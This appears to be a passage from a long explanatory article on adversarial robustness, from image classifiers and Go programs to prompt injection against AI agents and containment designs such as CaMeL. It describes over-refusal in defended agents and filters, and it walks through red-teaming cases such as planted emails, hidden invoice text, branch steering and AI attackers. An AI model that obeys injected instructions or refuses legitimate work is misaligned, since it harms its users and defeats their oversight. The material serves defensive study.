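| ImageNet | 4 levels | 91% | 79% | 60% |

Making a classifier robust still reduces its accuracy. The robust CIFAR-10 classifier makes several times as many mistakes on unaltered photographs as the best standard classifier, and an attacker can still make it misclassify about a quarter of them.

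Bartoldson and colleagues set the CIFAR-10 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They measured how robustness changed with network size, the number of training images and the quality of computer-generated training images, then fitted curves to the results. They found that earlier record-holders had used computation inefficiently. A better-balanced design beat the old record with 20% less training computation, and the largest version gained about 3 percentage points. But the curves rose slowly and flattened at about 90%, so the team concluded that scale alone could not practically take networks far beyond 74%.

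They then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that people would also level off near 90%. Some of the attacks had changed the picture so much that it no longer matched its original label, as may have happened in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment. The human study was small and the 90% limit is a long extrapolation, but together they suggest that about 10 of the 26 points between the record and 100% are unattainable for any classifier, and that the other 16 or so are real errors.

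A high score under AutoAttack also leaves open the possibility that a better attack would work. Certified robustness removes that doubt by proving that no change within the budget can alter the label. One widely used method, randomised smoothing, adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies every copy and returns the commonest label. If that label wins in a share p of the noisy copies, then moving the image by a Euclidean distance ε cannot reduce its share below

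Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

If ε is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), this stays above one half and the label does not change. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, no change smaller than 1.16 can alter the label. The proof uses the same flat-boundary geometry as the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, but here it helps the defender.

The guarantees cover only small changes to an image. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for changes with a Euclidean size of up to 0.5, whereas turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.7. Certification also requires classifying thousands of noisy copies of each image, and because the guarantee relies on an estimate from those copies, it has a small chance of being wrong.

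### Go programs

In Go, the rules decide who won, so there is no argument about whether an attack has changed the right answer. Go programs also seem well placed to resist attack, because the best are far stronger than any person and have trained by playing opponents that try to beat them.

In 2022, researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in more than 97% of games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings. The adversary generally plays so poorly that amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a group of the adversary's stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, even though the whole board is visible and contains the information needed to detect it. A human amateur learned the same trick and used it to beat a top program.

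Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). For each, they trained a new adversary that could query the defended program without limit.

| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% |

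Some of the defences worked well against the old attacks but failed against new ones, even though most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring. The defended programs had learned to handle particular versions of the attack without learning what made it dangerous. The vision transformer result suggests that the weakness doesn't come from one network design, although all three programs learned Go in much the same way.

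### What a resistance rate means

The most recent figures for AI agents come mainly from the developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's most capable model at its release in September, resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. Indirect injections are those placed outside the user's own message. The percentage is an average per attempt. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an OpenAI model trained to find them, which can revise an attack based on the target's response.

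*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports scores of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models in the same family. Both figures are second-hand, from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card.

A resistance rate of 97% offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can usually try again. If attempts were independent, the formula for repeated tries against randomly chosen classifiers would give the following chances of at least one success.

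| Resistance per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 50 | In 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.80% | 35% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 97.13% | 25% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 99.79% | 2% | 10% | 65% |

Attempts are not really independent, though. In late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack got past Opus 4.5, an older model, 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts, and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%.

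This is probably partly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 3% of scenarios fail every time and the rest never do. The average resistance is 97%, but 50 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario have only a 3% chance of success. More generally, if each scenario has a fixed success rate and attempts within it are independent, applying the formula to the average rate gives the highest possible chance of success. So 77% is an upper limit for an attacker that simply keeps trying one randomly chosen scenario. An attacker that learns from its failures or picks the weakest scenario can exceed that limit.

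The setting can affect resistance to attack more than the choice of model does. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

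### The latest agents

Later models have done much better. The table lists the main results from 2026. Gray Swan is a security company that runs public attack competitions, and its benchmark for OpenAI consisted of 1,810 attacks selected from those competitions. The attacks were fixed in advance, so they were not tailored to the model being tested.

| Model | Attacks | Success rate | What it counts |
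|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's collection | 27.0% | Scenarios broken within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collection | 8.5% | Scenarios broken within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red | 0.21% | Single attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test | 5.5% | Success within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | 2.0% | Success within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Attacks on a browser agent | 0% | 129 test scenarios |

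The Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which takes them from Anthropic's system card. They can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because the two companies may have used different versions of the benchmark or different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported there, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

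OpenAI's most demanding tests targeted "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and handle a user's email and other recurring work. A version of GPT-Red, with information about the agent's tools and its rules for asking the user's permission, wrote malicious emails with realistic senders. In one test, each of 100 agents received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks. In another, the attacker repeatedly refined a single email using feedback from each failure, making 2,638 attempts in 100 separate chains. OpenAI observed no successful attacks in either test.

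None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded. If they had been independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.11%, with 95% confidence. But attempts in the same chain are closely related, so a more cautious estimate treats each chain as one trial and concludes that fewer than about 3% of such chains would succeed. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar attackers. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the agents' confirmation rules in response, and says it is still working on known vulnerabilities.

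Public competitions bring in attackers the developers did not choose. Dziemian (2026) describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. This is strong evidence that each model had weaknesses people could find, but it doesn't tell us much about how often attacks succeed. With about 21,000 attacks per model, even a model that resisted 99.99% of them would fail about twice on average.

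People are also no longer the strongest attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a comparison on a copy of an earlier competition. The AI attacker GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and human testers found one in 13%. In another trial, GPT-Red refined an attack in simulation and then used it on an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. The machine cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

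### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Many defences have looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' creators had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They gave the attackers generous resources, so the results show what a determined attacker could do rather than how a typical one performs.

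*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but smaller gap for agents. Across an undefended small model and seven defences, the most successful fixed attack on each worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. On a second model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These comparisons probably exaggerate the gap, because the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40 that were chosen for being vulnerable.

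He and colleagues trace the failures to the defences' shared assumption that an injection can be recognised by how the text an agent has read looks or behaves. The attacker controls that text and can reword a command until it no longer looks like one. Rewording doesn't change the user's request, so the researchers trained an agent to reason before each action about whether the action follows from that request. Each of six adaptive attacks then succeeded in fewer than 10% of the 40 cases. The average success rates on two models were 2.92% and 3.75%, or 7 and 9 successes in 240 trials.

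Fixed tests can also exaggerate progress between generations of a model. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the most severe biology prompts and GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%. Attack models had written those prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so the older model was almost certain to score poorly. Astra's score is more informative because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to make training data.

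### When more attacks make a weaker defence

A study from November 2026 found that adding more practice attacks to adversarial training may not help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes how researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks.

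| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The researchers attribute this to the attack tools, which are rewarded for success and so tend to find one trick that works and repeat it in different words. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but the checks measured only differences in wording. RL-Hammer's creators had reported that it could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of attacks may therefore be rewordings of a few tricks, in which case the model learns to resist only those few.

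A difference of eight tasks in 40 could plausibly be due to chance, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The study also compares one trained model with another, so it doesn't show that adversarial training is worse than no adversarial training. But the explanation fits what happened in Go, where programs trained on known attacks lost to new versions of those attacks.

*PIPETTE* (2026), which reports this finding, also proposes a remedy. Its system sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. The defending model earns its reward only if it both resists the attack and finishes the user's task. Ready-made attacks succeeded against the resulting agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. According to Zorz, attackers that rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable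 tasks.

OpenAI has dealt with the same problem by training an attacker, GPT-Red, together with a varied group of defenders. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and completing their task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. An early version discovered a type of attack that imitates the target model's own reasoning. This attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The process resembles the coevolution of cuckoos and their hosts, except that one company controls both sides and can run many rounds of training before releasing the defender.

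### The cost in usefulness

An agent that ignored everything it read would be immune to prompt injection but nearly useless. Some defences unintentionally push agents slightly in this direction. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) describe an agent whose user asked it to change a password without further help. The original model found the verification code with its tools and completed the change. After defensive training, the model stopped and asked the user for the code. Its training had repeatedly penalised it for following planted instructions and seldom rewarded it for acting on legitimate guidance from the same sources.

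Dhouib and colleagues designed a training method to avoid this. A frozen copy of the model first invents tasks, many of which can be completed only by following genuine guidance from a tool, and solves them. It then writes injections to insert into what the tools return. A second copy reads the tampered version and learns to predict the same next words that the frozen copy predicted from the clean one. For each word, training minimises

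D(q ‖ p),

where q is the frozen copy's set of probabilities for the next word, p is the second copy's, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two are identical. The second copy also trains on clean versions, so that it doesn't drift away from its normal behaviour. It therefore learns to act as though the injection were absent, instead of learning to distrust its tools.

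On one model, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%. Completion of ordinary tasks fell by 1 percentage point, compared with 7 for an equally robust earlier method. The agent also completed more tasks under attack, 80.5% instead of 64.0%. However, the attacks were all fixed in advance, and the record of earlier defences is a good reason to wait for adaptive tests.

OpenAI says that training with GPT-Red left its models' normal capabilities unaffected and did not make them refuse more legitimate requests. The hardened model in the November study completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%. So it seems that models can resist the injections tested so far without losing much usefulness.

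Filters against dangerous requests show a clearer trade-off. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested OpenAI's biology safeguards with requests it thought the system should refuse and requests it considered harmless.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 4.7% |

The method for separating a bird's eyesight from its strictness also applies to these systems. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both harmful and harmless requests, the two rates give a d of about 2.7 for the older system and 2.6 for the newer one. The newer system therefore seems no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. It catches more harmful requests because its threshold is stricter, which also makes it flag more harmless ones. These estimates are rough because the rates are rounded and the curves may have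 other shapes.

A stricter threshold may still be right if a miss could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic similarly accepted a "temporarily wider safety margin" in Opus 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards while it works on reducing false alarms. OpenAI warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores against jailbreaks may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

### Does computation favour the attacker or the defender?

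Attackers and defenders can both use more computation. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues compared how much each side gains from doing so, using language models that performed simple classification tasks. Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Using more computation for an attack steadily raised its success rate, with or without adversarial training. For every model they studied, increasing the attack's computation helped the attacker more than the same proportional increase in adversarial training helped the defender. But the trend across model sizes suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with larger models.

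A defender can also use more computation while the model is running. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that letting two early reasoning models think for longer made many attacks less successful, often bringing the success rate close to zero. The models had not been trained against those attacks. There were important exceptions. Separately, KataGo still loses to its adversary even with far more time to search for each move.

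These studies compare rates of return, but the outcome also depends on how much each side can spend. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training on text. One part of the automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time, counting only the time used to run Astra itself. The searchers could also read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safety rules, which outsiders can't see. Few criminals could match these resources, and the company can spread the expense over all its users.

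The developer of a closed model can now test attacks on it more extensively than almost any attacker can. This advantage is smaller for models whose weights are public. The developer also has to find the weaknesses that matter before release, while attackers can keep looking for as long as the model is in use.

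## Containment: limiting what a fooled agent can do

Training has made successful attacks on the best agents rare, but nobody has shown that it can eliminate them. In December 2025 David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully mitigated. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by setting the structure of the command before they insert the visitor's text, so the database can't treat the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, so David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they lack themselves. David C advises limiting the damage an attack can do, and considering not using a language model where designers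 can't accept the remaining risk.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. In one example that OpenAI's automated attacker found, a user asked the company's browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and a planted email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) develops the comparison with social engineering (manipulating people into breaking security rules). A customer-service worker who can give refunds will sometimes believe a false story, so the employer uses software to cap the refunds.

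But OpenAI also hopes that trained resistance will become good enough. It wants users to trust an agent as they would a "security-aware colleague or friend", and it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, though using such a model may not always be practical or affordable. Some outside researchers are doubtful. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security said that searching for attacks catches obvious failures without changing the underlying problem (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

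The hopeful view doesn't require perfect resistance. Companies already let employees pay invoices, although fraudsters sometimes fool them. Whether a given level of resistance is enough depends on all three terms of

expected loss = number of attacks × success rate × loss per success.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 malicious emails a year and 0.2% of them succeed. If an attacker can take at most $500 each time, the company loses up to $1,000 a year. If the limit is $100,000, it loses up to $200,000. Training reduces the success rate, and containment reduces the loss per success. A better email can raise the success rate but not a spending cap that ordinary software enforces.

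### Paying an invoice

Fraudsters have begun to target agents that handle invoices. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails that the company Sublime Security observed in October 2026. They carried fake invoices for about $88,000, mostly addressed to financial controllers, and invisible text meant for any AI agent that read the message.

Suppose a company tells its agent to pay a $2,000 invoice that its cleaning firm emailed. The agent can read the inbox and the company's files, send email and make payments. An attacker who tampers with the invoice could hide a command in it for the agent to email the customer list to a stranger, or could simply replace the cleaning firm's account number with their own.

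**Least privilege** means giving the agent only the permissions its task needs. If the agent can't open the customer list or email strangers, the hidden command fails even if the agent tries to obey it. But the agent has to make payments, so the false account number still works, up to whatever limit the company has set.

David C recommends a simple version of this principle, in which a model that reads someone's text keeps only that person's privileges. The cleaning firm may ask for money but can't move it out of the company's account, so an agent that followed the rule strictly could read the firm's invoice but not pay it.

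Another rule of thumb, from Meta, is that unless a person approves its actions, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security researcher Ariel Fogel considers the rule helpful but incomplete. Fogel said that some attacks need only two of the properties, and that lists of approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier because they included the commands the attacker needed. Narrow permissions also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that isolating a coding agent's tools is safe but requires someone to configure each new capability.

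**Human approval** means the agent asks before it pays. This works if the person compares the account number with a reliable record, but people who see many such requests tend to stop checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a test that the blog Hyrax describes, people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier caught 89%. The share people caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was using the results to justify asking users less often, and the test involved commands rather than payments, but the decline is what one would expect from fatigue.

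*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. In a made-up example, ten of an agent's actions in a day are harmful. If the agent asks only about the riskiest tenth of its actions, the reviewer might see eight of the harmful ones and catch six. If it asks about everything, the reviewer sees all ten but, after hundreds of requests, might catch only one or two. Telling users to be more careful may not help much either, because people often don't notice when their attention lapses, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI.

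*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes **separating the planner from the reader**. One model plans the task and uses tools without receiving untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but has no tools. For the invoice, the planner decides in advance to find the email, have the reader extract the amount and account number, and pay. The reader may try to follow the hidden command, but it can't send email, and the planner never receives the command.

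This arrangement doesn't stop the attacker from changing the account number. The reader returns the false number, and the planner's next step sends money to it.

**Tracking where data came from** addresses this weakness. Software marks the account number as coming from an email and checks the mark before allowing the payment.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues combined the last two designs in CaMeL, which they described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of the language Python. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

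```
email = find_email(sender="cleaning firm", date="today")
invoice = ask_reader("Find the amount and account number", email)
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

A special interpreter then runs the program:

1. It labels the email with its source and with who may see it.
2. It copies the labels to anything calculated from the email, including the account number.
3. Before each use of a tool, it checks the labels against a policy. The policy here might allow payments only to accounts on the company's supplier list.
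4. If the account isn't on the list, the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the user.

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add a step to the program, because the planner writes the program before anything reads the text. It also guarantees that no tool call can violate the policy, provided the labels are right. Neither guarantee requires the reader to resist manipulation, so a cleverer injection helps the attacker only if it works through a step that the program and the policy already allow.

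The guarantee reduces the number of tasks an agent can complete. In the original tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The losses were larger in later tests. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. Turning the policies on cut the completion rate from 67% with one model and 71% with the other to 37.5% with each, and CaMeL then blocked the attack in every run that finished. In *AgentSys* (2026), which used the weaker model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30% of ordinary tasks.

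Much of the loss comes from planning before reading. If the email says that the invoice is on a website, an ordinary agent can go there, but CaMeL can only follow steps its planner anticipated. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most defences can't support tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads, although such tasks are common.

Better planners reduce the loss in task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents shared. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

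CaMeL also uses more computation. *CapLite* (2026) measured 93,700 tokens (word fragments) per task for CaMeL, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. In the paper's tests, CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, while three less restrictive defences completed more tasks but let through between 214 and 676. The paper's own system stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with less than a fifth of the tokens. Some of the extra computation therefore comes from CaMeL's design rather than from containment in general.

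### Gaps in the guarantee

A guarantee for one agent may not hold when several agents work together. Suppose one agent reads invoices and writes to a second agent that makes payments. If the first copies text from an invoice into its message, the second treats that text as part of its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a database of job applicants. A command planted in the database passed through two agents to a third, which emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though CaMeL protected all three agents.

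Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the separate channels. One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without these protections. The researchers warn that this may reflect the fixed set of attacks rather than immunity, and the same caution applies to the other results of zero.

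Labels can also miss an indirect leak. Garby and colleagues give the example of a program that changes a variable only if a bank balance is low. An unchanged variable therefore reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only when the program actually changes it, so the program could send the unchanged value to anyone. The attacker doesn't write CaMeL's program, so they could exploit this leak only if the program happened to contain this pattern. Garby and colleagues closed the gap in their own system and checked the proof by computer.

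*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) compares CaMeL with other defences that enforce rules outside the model. It notes that researchers have tested these systems mostly against fixed attacks, and that earlier defences looked strong in such tests until attackers adapted to them. The paper reports an adaptive test of one system, Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. With a small model, Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

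This is encouraging but weak evidence. The adaptive attack used a single handwritten template that made the planted command sound harmless, which may have made the agent less likely to follow it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Such defences will probably still hold up better than detectors, because an attacker can get past a detector by rewording a command, but rules outside the model force the attacker to reach the goal through permitted actions.

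### Does containment avoid the perception problem?

If ordinary software controls what an agent can do, the agent's ability to recognise a fake matters little for the hidden command to send the customer list, but much more for the false account number.

CaMeL stops a payment to an unfamiliar account only if the supplier list is right. If the attacker writes a week earlier to say the cleaning firm has changed banks, and an employee updates the list, the interpreter finds the attacker's account on a trusted list and allows the payment. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes source labelling as under-specified in every system it surveyed. Most of these systems trust whatever the user enters, which is a mistake if the user has pasted text from a stranger.

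Somebody also has to write the policy. CaMeL requires users to specify and maintain security rules, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds such rules hard to get right. Progent has a language model write and update its rules, which gives an attacker another model to fool. When a legitimate payment falls outside the rules, a tired person may have to judge whether the invoice is genuine.

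Sometimes the user's request leaves no safe rule to apply. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner can approve certain uses of outside data in advance, before the agent has read any of it. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both failures came from the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a request for money. The agent did what the user had asked, so Garby and colleagues consider the case beyond any defence that works by tracking data. CaMeL's threat model had already excluded the same case.

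The problem is more obvious for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL's design to such agents. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a program with branches for whatever might appear. These programs averaged 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading undefended models.

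The planner might include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. They call this branch steering, because the attacker picks among the permitted steps instead of adding a new one. To guard against it, they had a second model check the first one's report. They then got past that check by making small, gradient-guided changes to the advertisement's pixels, so the agent was still vulnerable to adversarial images despite its rigid plan.

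So containment still requires someone to recognise fakes, but it can make that task easier. An agent with broad powers has to judge every sentence of every message it reads, while the invoice agent's employer only has to judge whether a new account number belongs to the supplier. That question might come up a few times a month, and an employee can settle it by phoning a number the company already had. Containment doesn't make it any easier to judge requests that nobody can check in time.

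### Which harms have a limit

The table applies the designs to the invoice agent.

| Harm | What limits it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden command triggers an action the user didn't request | Narrow permissions, or a plan written before reading | Another agent treats the command as its user's request |
| Money goes to a stranger's account | A supplier list and approval of new accounts | The list is wrong or the approver is careless |
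| A real supplier's invoice shows too high an amount | A spending cap | The company overpays up to the cap |
| Private data reaches an outsider | Rules about who may receive each item | The labels miss an indirect leak |
| The user believes a false summary | None of these designs | The user acts on it |

A cap has to cover the total as well as each payment. With a limit of $5,000 per payment, an attacker who succeeded once a week could take $260,000 in a year. A company that provides agents to a million people faces a similar problem, because an attack that takes $50 from each person could take $50 million. Acting quickly can also limit the loss, since a bank can sometimes recall a transfer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency, which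 is usually impossible to recover.

The last row of the table is the hardest to contain. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe an attack that their security company demonstrated on a bank's assistant. The attacker sent a customer €0.02 with an instruction planted in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant could show a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. The assistant didn't need the power to move money, because the customer might move it after reading the message. CaMeL explicitly excludes misleading text from the attacks it is meant to prevent. So even when an agent only writes summaries, the harm it can do is limited only if readers check them before acting.

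### Tolerance and layers in nature

Biologists distinguish resistance, which makes exploiters succeed less, from tolerance, which reduces the damage when they do succeed. Reed warblers have little room for tolerance within a nest, but hosts whose young can survive beside a parasite have more. Juan José Soler and colleagues found that magpies living alongside great spotted cuckoos lay larger clutches than magpies elsewhere. The extra eggs may help the parents raise some young of their own, although other differences between the regions could also explain the larger clutches.

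Tolerance helps the host without giving the parasite a reason to evolve a better disguise, but it does nothing to make parasites rarer. Reimbursing fraud victims has the same drawback. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from December 2026, asks who should bear the loss when someone tricks an agent into paying a fraudster. Making the bank pay would protect the customer, but the fraudster would keep the money. Most containment does more than tolerance. A spending cap, for example, reduces the attacker's gain as well as the victim's loss. If the gain falls below the cost of preparing an attack, the attacks may stop.

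Some animals also have several lines of defence. Azure-winged magpies both attack adult cuckoos and reject their eggs. But one successful defence can weaken selection for the next. Nicholas Britton, Robert Planqué and Nigel Franks modelled this effect in 2007 and called it strategy blocking.

Suppose, again with made-up figures, that cuckoos lay in 20% of a host species' nests. A second defence, rejecting cuckoo chicks, would save half a brood in each nest with a cuckoo chick, but mistakes would reduce the brood by an average of 3% in each nest without one.

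| | Nests with a cuckoo chick | Gain from rejecting chicks | Loss from mistakes | Net effect per nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No egg rejection | 20% | 0.100 | 0.024 | +0.076 |
| Hosts reject 90% of cuckoo eggs | 2% | 0.010 | 0.029 | −0.019 |

Selection favours rejecting chicks when hosts don't reject eggs. Once hosts reject most cuckoo eggs, rejecting chicks as well does more harm than good, so it doesn't evolve, even though some cuckoos still get through. Britton and colleagues suggested that this helps to explain why reed warblers reject eggs but not chicks, while superb fairy-wrens reject chicks but not eggs. Lotem's argument about the danger of learning from a first brood could also explain the warblers' behaviour.

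A company can add a spending cap to an agent that resists nearly every attack, even if no attack has yet succeeded. The company can plan for a rare loss that would bankrupt it, whereas selection on warblers depends on what has actually happened to them. If a model misses 1% of attacks, a reviewer misses 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% get through. But if every forged invoice that fools the model also fools the reviewer, the reviewer adds no protection. A second layer helps most when it relies on different evidence, such as a telephone call instead of another look at the invoice.

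Something like strategy blocking can still happen inside a company. As models get better at resisting attacks, reviewers see fewer real ones and have less to keep them alert. Managers may also drop a check that hasn't caught anything for a year. Airports have dealt with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners inspect, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many fakes they miss. A company could similarly test the people who approve its agents' payments by sending them harmless forged invoices.
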